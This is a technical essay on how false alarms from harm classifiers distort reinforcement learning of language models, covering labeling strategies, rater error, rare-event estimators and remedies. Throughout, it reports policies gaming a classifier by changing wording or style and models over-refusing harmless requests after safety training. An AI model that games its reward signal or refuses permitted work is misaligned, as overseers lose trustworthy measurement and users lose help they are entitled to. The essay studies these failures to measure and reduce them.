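The estimate of 90 is close to the true total of 100, but the labels are also consistent with a total of about 190. Only 10 of the 98,911 unflagged outputs are harmful, so a sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none. If the sample did contain one, it would count as about 33 harmful outputs, and the estimate would rise to 123. Lowering the upper limit for missed harm to 10 would require about 30,000 labels on unflagged outputs.

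Labeling only flagged outputs would count harm as removed when the detector had started to miss it. Detecting a halving of the detected harm this way would take about 570 labels per model, drawn from 52,000 generated outputs.

*Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) estimates how common political comments are using Neyman allocation, which gives the most precise overall estimate for a fixed number of labels. It assigns labels to each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of the labels within it. In the example, 77% of the labels would go to unflagged outputs, even though they contain only a tenth of the harm. The formula then suggests that about 7,900 labels per model could detect a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, a sixth of the number for random sampling. That figure is optimistic because it relies on a normal approximation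 even though the unflagged sample would contain less than one harmful output on average. Dividing the unflagged outputs further by raw score would help if most missed harm scored just below the threshold.

Most of the saving comes from choosing which outputs to label. If people instead labeled a random sample and used the classifier's verdicts on the rest to refine the estimate, they would save only about 7% of the labels, because the correlation between flag and harm is 0.27. Zhang cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues showing that such refinements can't reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

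### When the raters make mistakes

These calculations assume that the human labels are correct. Dobi and colleagues show that if 0.1% of content is harmful and a labeler wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless content, about half of the content marked as harmful is harmless. The same arithmetic applies to human raters. If they also miss 10% of real harm, a fall in the true harm rate from 0.1% to 0.05% would appear as a fall from 0.19% to 0.145%. Detecting this smaller fall with random sampling would take about 130,000 labels per model, instead of the 47,000 needed with correct labels.

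In the stratified example, the same error rate would produce about three false positives among the 3,000 unflagged outputs. Each would represent 33 outputs, so together they would roughly double the estimated harm. With so few cases, several experts could easily review each one. Missed harm is harder to correct because nobody reviews the outputs that the first rater passed.

Raters may also make the same mistakes as the classifier. If they wrongly confirmed 5% of its false alarms, they would add about 50 false cases to the 90 real ones. A policy that learned to avoid false alarms would then seem less harmful, even by human judgment. Mixing flagged and unflagged outputs and hiding the flags from raters would reduce this risk, but it would not help if the raters found frank medical language or swearing harmful. Reasonable people often disagree about such cases. For the original model of Welbl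 and colleagues, agreement between raters was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, subtracts the labeler's false-alarm rate from the measured rate and divides the result by the labeler's Youden's J. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. But when harm is rare, the correction requires a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes about 100,000 outputs known to be harmless.

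The error rates also have to be measured on outputs from the model under evaluation. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, where the first was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate. One judge's raw verdicts placed the first model 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the gap to 33 points, because the judge's J was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Training against a harm classifier could similarly make the classifier's error rates differ between a policy and its reference policy, so rates measured before training may not apply afterward.

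### Estimators for rare outputs

Several recent methods estimate the probability of rare outputs with far fewer samples than direct sampling, but they don't solve the labeling problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling. It alters a model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, samples from this unsafe version, and weights each answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. Its estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities near 0.01% from 500 samples per request. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) creates the unsafe version by training instead, and was also more efficient on average than direct sampling.

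In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do not need an unsafe version of the model. They pause the model partway through its answers, copy the beginnings that seem to be heading toward harm, drop some of the others, and reweight the answers so that the estimate stays unbiased.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of requests to forecast the worst result among a much larger set. In tests of chemical and biological misuse, they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful for planning a release but too imprecise to detect a halving of harm.

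*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies even rarer events, with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, but only for single tokens in small models. They report that the search-based methods from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) often find no input that produces the rarest tokens, and so return an estimate of zero.

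Most of these methods define harm by an automatic judge's score or a particular string of text. Even a perfect estimate of the example classifier's flag rate would be 1.09%, eleven times the true harm rate. The methods would be more useful here if people labeled the sampled outputs, because an unsafe version of the policy would produce harmful outputs much more often, possibly including kinds that the classifier misses.

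### A proposed comparison of matched policies

Accurate harm rates still wouldn't show which flags caused a change. An experiment could test this by training several copies of the same model with the same prompts, random seeds, helpfulness reward and KL penalty, but with different flags counting toward the harm penalty:

- all flags
- only flags that people have confirmed as true
- only false alarms
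- all flags, shuffled at random among the outputs to the same prompt
- no flags.

This is a proposal, and nobody seems to have run the full set on a harm classifier. Training should subtract the group mean from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation. At the start of training, the average push from all flags then equals the push from true flags plus the push from false alarms. Dividing would break this equality.

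| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| True flags reduce harm about as much as all flags do, and false alarms don't reduce it | The policy learned about harm from the true flags |
| False alarms alone reduce harm | The policy avoids something that harmful text and false alarms share, or it refuses more |
| False alarms alone make a harmless style rarer, and true flags don't | False alarms caused the loss of that style |
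| True flags alone also make the style rarer | Even a perfect classifier would have this effect |
| Shuffled flags cause the same change as all flags | The change comes from training noise and not from what the flags say |

The formula for the best policy gives a baseline for the second row. If the policy can adjust only how often it writes harm, penalizing false alarms alone should raise the harm rate by about 1% of its value per unit of k. A clear fall would mean that the false alarms had taught the policy something about harm.

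The shuffled flags follow a method from animal psychology. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical models on a simple game. One model's rewards depended on its answers, while its twin received the same rewards whatever it answered. The first model later learned a new task faster than its twin. Copies trained without game rewards learned about as fast as the twins, so the difference arose mostly because the training helped the first model, not because it harmed the twin. A copy trained with no flags would provide the same kind of baseline here, as would an untrained model like the one Zhang used to check for existing errors.

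Schulz also shows a problem with letting each copy write its own outputs. The two models soon gave different answers, so they practiced different things. In a second experiment, both trained on the same prewritten answers. A harm experiment could do this too, but it would not show how a policy finds new ways to avoid flags. A copy trained on all flags will also probably get fewer of them over time, while the shuffled copy keeps getting them. The shuffled copy could instead get the same number of flags per prompt as its twin.

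Smaller comparisons of this kind exist. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two models that differ only in their safety training. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) includes a control that chooses which examples to treat as bad without using the checker's verdicts, but 29 of the 53 chosen examples were violations anyway. An experiment with shuffled flags should likewise count how many flags land on harmful outputs by chance.

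In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) changed only the labels. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without reinforcement learning. One set of labels came from a language model judge, and the other from fixed rules applied to that model's descriptions of the prompts and answers. The two sets differed on 93 of 443 pairs. Over five seeds, models trained on the judge's labels refused 45.6% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 40.5% for models trained on the rule-based labels. Refusals of toxic prompts did not detectably differ.

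The untrained model already refused 45.2% of the harmless prompts, so training on the judge's labels changed over-refusal little, while training on the rule-based labels reduced it. Lyu and Rahmani measured refusals but not harm, so their experiment can't show whether either set of labels reduced harm.

The full experiment would take a lot of human labor. With 1,024 outputs per batch, people would have to check about 11 flags at every step, or 11,000 over 1,000 steps, for each copy that needs confirmed labels. An easier first version could define "harm" as something a program can recognize exactly and give the classifier known false-alarm triggers, much as Egashira and colleagues planted faults in an arithmetic checker. Labeling would then take almost no human effort, and the researchers could make harm as rare as they liked.

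### Checks on harmless prompts

Changes in style are much easier to detect than changes in harm. In the earlier calculation for k = 3, a policy's use of a harmless style falls from 20% to 17.7%. About 4,500 outputs per model are enough to detect this, and a program can often count the uses of the style. Detecting the larger fall to 5.3% at k = 30 would take fewer than 100 outputs per model.

A developer could first compare the reference policy's false alarms with its unflagged answers to find the words, tones and lengths that set off the classifier. After training, the developer would check whether these features had become rarer on harmless prompts and whether refusals had increased. Both should be measured against the copy trained without flags, because a helpfulness reward can also change style and length. Rare topics should be tested with their own prompts, since a developer would learn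 more about how the model handles medication doses from a few hundred questions about them than from 100,000 ordinary conversations that hardly mention them.

Another check reuses old labels, so it needs no new human labeling. The developer takes the reference policy's true flags and false alarms, pairs each with an unflagged harmless answer to the same prompt, and calculates how much training changed the probability of each answer. If the policy learned only to avoid harm, the true flags should have lost probability relative to their partners, and the false alarms should not have. If it learned to avoid whatever the classifier flags, both groups should have lost probability relative to their partners. The check can't detect kinds of harm that never appeared in the reference policy's answers.

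Rewriting outputs can show how much of an improvement depends on wording. *Checking the Checkers* describes a policy trained against a model that scored its reasoning steps. Rephrasing the policy's answers removed 43% of its gain in reward. A developer could have a model rewrite outputs from before and after training in the same plain style, then run the harm classifier again. If much of the drop in flags disappears, the policy probably changed its wording more than its content. People would need to check a sample, because the rewriting might remove or add harm.

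### When a second classifier helps

A second classifier is cheaper than human raters, but it helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. Suppose it has the same error rates as the example classifier. If its errors were independent of the first one's, it would confirm 81 of the 90 true flags and only 10 of the 999 false alarms, so 89% of the shared flags would be correct. If it repeated half of the false alarms, only 14% of the shared flags would be correct.

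Language models often make the same errors. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. If two classifiers both react to swearing, a policy that stops swearing will look safer to both. Disagreement is also hard to interpret without human labels, as with the two judges in the Qwen3Guard experiment.

Before relying on a second classifier, a developer can test it on the first one's known false alarms. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the second should flag these texts about as often as it flags other harmless text. Classifiers with opposite biases are especially useful. For example, storytelling has opposite effects on WildGuard's and Llama Guard's false alarms, so using both could reveal a shift toward stories.

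## How can training recover the true harm signal?

A developer who finds that a policy is avoiding false alarms can change the training prompts, check the flags, adjust the reward for known errors, or reward something besides the absence of a flag. These remedies remove different errors, and the most important ones target systematic false alarms, because random ones mostly cancel out over a long run. The best candidates are training on prompts where harm is common and having a reviewer with different blind spots check the flags. Even a perfect classifier can cause over-refusal, so training also needs to reward useful answers.

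### Training where harm is common

Precision rises with the harm rate, which a developer can raise by choosing harder prompts. When GPT-5.4 answered OpenAI's hard prompts, about 20% of its outputs broke the harassment rules. At a harm rate of 20%, the example classifier's precision is 96%, compared with 8.3% at 0.1%.

With harder prompts, a batch of 1,024 outputs still contains about eight false alarms, down from ten, but it has 184 true flags instead of about one. Collecting 184 true flags on ordinary prompts would take 200 batches and produce about 2,000 false alarms. Harder prompts therefore help mainly because the developer can teach the same lesson in a much shorter run, which gives systematic false alarms less time to add up.

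Giving rare flags more weight would not recover the true harm signal, because it magnifies true flags and false alarms alike. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, by Budianu and Bejar, describes a similar danger for an algorithm that gives extra weight to rare successes. If the checker accepts a single wrong answer on a hard problem, that answer gets the largest weight.

The 96% figure assumes the error rates stay the same, but harmless answers to hard prompts often look more dangerous than ordinary text. At its default threshold, the reasoning classifier of Chegini and colleagues has a detection rate of 76.9% and a false-alarm rate of 15.3%, so its precision at a 20% harm rate would be only 56%. Precision also drops as training lowers the harm rate, so the developer eventually has to find new prompts or switch off the penalty.

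### Searching for rare failures

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) paid contractors to find a classifier's rare failures. A language model continued fan-fiction stories by one sentence, and the classifier had to block any sentence in which a character was injured. In a random test set, 2.4% of the continuations contained an injury. The contractors wrote stories that were meant to contain injuries but that the classifier scored as safe. Other people then labeled 46% of the handwritten examples as injurious, and 62% to 84% of those written with a tool that suggested word substitutions.

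Contractors took 13 to 44 minutes on average to find one failure, depending on the classifier and whether they had the tool. Labeling outputs at random would be far slower. In the running example, about one in 9,900 unflagged outputs is harmful, so someone labeling one per minute would need about 165 hours to find a harmful one.

Training on these examples doubled the time contractors needed to find new ones. On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations both before and after this training, but with so few misses to begin with, the test could hardly have shown an improvement.

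The search also did not reduce false alarms, because it targeted only missed harm. Ziegler and colleagues set a very strict threshold, at which the classifier flagged about 25% of harmless continuations. At a harm rate of 2.4%, about nine in ten flags would be wrong. These errors are tolerable in a filter, which replaces a flagged sentence with another, and raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. If the flags were used in a reward, they would penalize about a quarter of harmless sentences, and the policy might stop writing about hospitals or fights. To reduce false alarms, a developer could ask people to find harmless text that the classifier flags, then retrain it on those examples.

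It is uncertain how well training on hard prompts carries over to ordinary use. The formula for the best policy treats each prompt separately, so under that formula, training on hard prompts would change nothing on other prompts. Any benefit in ordinary use has to come from generalization, which can also spread refusals. The benefit also depends on how closely the hard prompts match ordinary ones. A policy trained on weapons requests, for example, may learn little about harassment, which is much more common in ordinary replies.

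### Having a second reviewer check the flags

Only about 1.1% of outputs draw a flag in the running example, so a second reviewer can afford to look at all of them. Suppose the reviewer confirms 95% of true flags and 5% of false alarms, and makes errors independently of the classifier. Of the 90 true flags among 100,000 outputs, 85.5 remain on average. Of the 999 false alarms, 50 remain. Precision rises to

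85.5 / (85.5 + 50) = 63%.

The reviewer also rejects a few true flags, so Youden's J falls slightly, from 0.89 to 0.85. But the correlation between flag and harm rises from 0.27 to 0.73, and in Rad and colleagues' theory this correlation determines the speed of learning.

Correlated errors undo most of this gain. In the table, the correlation is the same for both kinds of error, and each reviewer's error rates stay fixed.

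| Correlation between errors | False alarms that the reviewer confirms | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 35% |
| 0.10 | 27% | 24% |
| 0.21 | 51% | 15% |

The last row uses the average correlation of 0.21 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found between the errors of ten language-model judges. Together, the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. When errors are this rare, a correlation of 0.21 means that the reviewer repeats half of the classifier's false alarms. Harm classifiers may have a different correlation, and the correlation varied widely between pairs of judges.

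Using a more accurate reviewer may not make its errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge, and that combining the two kinds in stages brought only small gains.

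Running the same classifier twice removes only random errors, while people can also remove the systematic ones that they don't share.

The closest test of rechecking flags comes from mathematics. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a small language model that rechecks answers rejected by a rule-based checker. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. According to *Checking the Checkers*, repairing these errors raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. In the running example, 92% of flags are wrong, so a reviewer would have more errors to repair, but its own errors would also matter more.

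### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If the errors are random, a developer can try to correct the reward without finding out which flags are wrong. Applied to a reward, the label correction of Natarajan and colleagues gives

corrected flag = (flag − f) / (s − f),

which averages 0 for harmless outputs and 1 for harmful ones.

The corrected reward is unbiased, but with constant error rates it barely changes training. The correction subtracts the same constant from every flag and multiplies the result by 1/0.89, or 1.12. In group normalization, subtracting the group mean cancels the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor. If training doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction has the same effect as raising λ by 12%. Either way, there are still eleven false alarms for every true flag.

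The correction also leaves systematic errors. If some kind of harmless text has a false-alarm rate f(x) that differs from f, its corrected flag averages (f(x) − f) / (s − f) instead of zero.

Separate rates for each kind of prompt could help where the classifier flags good answers more often than bad ones. On those prompts, s − f is negative, so dividing by it reverses the direction of training. But a developer would first have to discover that the classifier fails on those prompts.

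*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the unbiased estimate a backward correction and also proposes a forward correction, which reweights the terms of the gradient so that the average update points in the right direction. The forward correction needs only the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers, which corresponds to the false-alarm rate.

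For a harm flag, the weights f − 1 for flagged outputs and f for unflagged ones have this property. On harmless outputs they average

f(f − 1) + (1 − f)f = 0,

and on harmful outputs they average −(s − f). Needing only f is convenient when harm is rare, because harmless outputs are plentiful. Labeling 10,000 of them would measure a rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points, whereas measuring s requires a large collection of harmful outputs. But these weights are just f minus the flag, so subtracting a group mean would again leave the same advantages as the plain flag. A correction can make a difference only if it acts after the normalization or changes its scale.

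Cai and colleagues found that both corrections did better than uncorrected training in their mathematics experiments, and that the forward version learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. They also had a small language model recheck rejected answers during training to update the estimated error rate. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate, which fits the algebra above.

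El Mansouri and colleagues also correct the scale. They estimate the standard deviation the true rewards would have had and divide by that instead. They tested this on school mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, using two reward models as checkers.

| Reward model | No correction | Unbiased reward only | Unbiased reward and corrected scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

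The full correction gained nearly three points with each reward model. The unbiased reward alone should have changed nothing, but it lowered one score by 3.7 points and raised the other by 0.8. Chance, or some other difference between the runs, may therefore have effects as large as the gain. *Checking the Checkers* also reports that these experiments left out GRPO's usual clipping, and restoring it in a short test improved the uncorrected noisy run by about 6 points.

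Even the corrected scale barely changes the advantage of a lone false alarm. In a group of eight outputs with one flag, the corrected formula gives an advantage of −2.70 instead of −2.65. The formula treats the flag as probably right, and eight outputs are too few to provide evidence that it is wrong.

Sampling more outputs might also counter random errors, but the benefits may be limited. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models on mathematics with artificial checker errors and varied the number of answers sampled per problem. The accuracy gap caused by the errors persisted even with substantially more computation.

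### Using an accurate judge part of the time

An accurate judge may be too expensive to use at every step, but using it at some steps can still help. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty checker and an error-free one in their arithmetic experiments. When the fault would have caused a plateau, using the error-free checker in one step out of ten mostly fixed the problem, and training was slower but no longer stalled. When the fault would have caused a collapse, one step in ten only delayed it, and preventing it required the error-free checker in every second step.

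In most cases, the models kept the habit that exploited the checker's fault but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then rewarded every answer equally, so the models learned only from the error-free steps.

Alternating between two judges would probably work less well on false alarms than on these faults, which let wrong answers through. If the steps are small, alternating is roughly like averaging the two judges' rewards. The table shows the effect at k = 3 on outputs that the cheap classifier always misjudges. Each figure is the share that remains of an output's probability relative to that of a harmless output that is never flagged.

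| Steps with an accurate judge | Harmless output with a recurring false alarm | Harmful output that the classifier misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 100% |
| One in ten | 7% | 74% |
| One in two | 22% | 22% |

Using an accurate harm judge on one training step in ten reduces missed harm by about a quarter but hardly protects wrongly flagged text. The judge doesn't reward harmless styles, so it doesn't push the policy back toward one it has stopped using. If only a few accurate judgments are available and false alarms are the main concern, it would be better to use them to review flags.

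### Rewarding useful answers

Rewarding useful answers, as the Qwen team's hybrid reward does, makes refusal a less rewarding way to avoid the classifier's errors, though it doesn't correct them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version from OpenAI. A language model answers narrow questions about each output, such as whether it refuses, apologizes or judges the user. A linear formula turns these answers into a score, which is added to a helpfulness score during training. The formula depends on the type of request, so refusing raises the reward when the model should refuse and lowers it when the model should answer.

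Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on helpfulness alone and with adding human ratings of safety. Human evaluators judged the results.

| Training | Unsafe responses | Refusals of acceptable requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Human safety ratings added | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 2.7% | 3.0% |

Rule-based rewards avoided most of the over-refusal but produced a few more unsafe responses than human ratings did. The first run with human ratings had refused every acceptable request in the test. Mu and colleagues traced this to the ratings, which included too few examples of bad refusals for the reward model to learn that refusing a harmless request was a mistake.

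They also varied the size of the grading model. Accuracy on their labeled examples ranged from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer acceptable requests and were about as safe. This is unusually direct evidence that grading errors can cause over-refusal, although the experiment doesn't separate false alarms from other errors.

The method moves some of the risk of labeling errors from outputs to prompts. If an automatic label wrongly marks a harmless request as one to refuse, training rewards the refusal. But prompt labels are easier to check than output labels, because the prompts stay the same throughout training. Mu and colleagues used about 6,700 safety-related conversations, which people could review in about 110 hours at a minute each.

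In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a simpler division. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason before answering, using GRPO and 2,000 prompts. For harmful prompts, the reward came from OpenAI's Moderation API, a harm classifier; for harmless prompts, from a reward model that scores general helpfulness.

The harm classifier therefore judged only answers to harmful prompts, where real harm is more common and precision should be higher. It could raise no false alarms on answers to harmless prompts, but nothing directly penalized harm in those answers. The reward also ignored harm scores below 0.1, so small differences between the scores of clearly safe answers had no effect.

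When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts, the reward soon reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model refused even harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts prevented this. In mixtures with 10% to 90% harmful prompts, a larger harmful share made the model safer but also more likely to refuse. Some of the harmless prompts were ambiguous and sounded dangerous. Including these reduced refusals without making the model less safe, probably because they showed the model where refusing was wrong. Kim and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest, a public set of safe requests with alarming wording, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

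Neither experiment shows whether the policy dropped harmless styles or topics while still answering. A helpfulness reward protects these only if it values them.

### When fixing one bias strengthens another

A developer who finds that a classifier penalizes long answers could subtract the effect of length from its score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such a correction can shift the optimization pressure to another feature. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a general reward model with GRPO and added a length penalty. The table compares runs without the penalty and with the largest penalty, averaged over four seeds.

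| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to favor confident answers. Brevity itself might also have caused some of the lost accuracy.

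The same thing could happen with a harm classifier. Suppose it flags 2% of short harmless answers, 3% of long ones without a disclaimer, and 2% of long ones with a disclaimer. A long answer with a disclaimer then has no advantage over a short one. If the developer subtracts one percentage point from the penalty on all long answers, the effective rates become 2%, 2% and 1%, and the policy can now reduce its penalty by writing long answers with disclaimers. The correction removes the bias against length but exposes a bias toward disclaimers that the length bias had offset.

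Testing the corrected classifier on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all give identical results on such a set, even when the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on the policy that trains on the reward. They recommend training a policy at least briefly, or selecting the highest-scoring of many samples, and then measuring true quality along with several features besides the corrected one. None of the 30 published correction methods they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it.

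### What the remedies cost

The table compares the human work for a run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 outputs each, at one minute per label. It leaves out computing costs.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | Human work | Tests in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | The weight of all false alarms relative to true flags | Little with existing prompts; 13 to 44 minutes per failure in the search by Ziegler and colleagues | With harm classifiers, but without a comparison to ordinary prompts |
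| Human review of every flag | Random and systematic false alarms | About 190 hours | Only an automated version, in mathematics |
| Correction for constant error rates | The weakening of the signal by random errors | About 170 hours to measure f on 10,000 outputs | In mathematics and programming |
| Accurate human labels in one step out of ten | Mostly missed harm | About 1,700 hours | In arithmetic, with an exact checker |
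| Rewards for useful answers | Over-refusal | About 110 hours to check 6,700 prompts | With harm classifiers and safety graders |

Reviewing flags takes about a ninth as much work as labeling every output in one step out of ten, and it removes far more false alarms. Correcting for constant error rates isn't worth the effort for the example classifier, since a developer could get the same 12% increase in λ by changing one setting.

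Like the Qwen team, Kim et al. and Mu et al. did not report false alarms before and after training, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from reducing the effect of false alarms.
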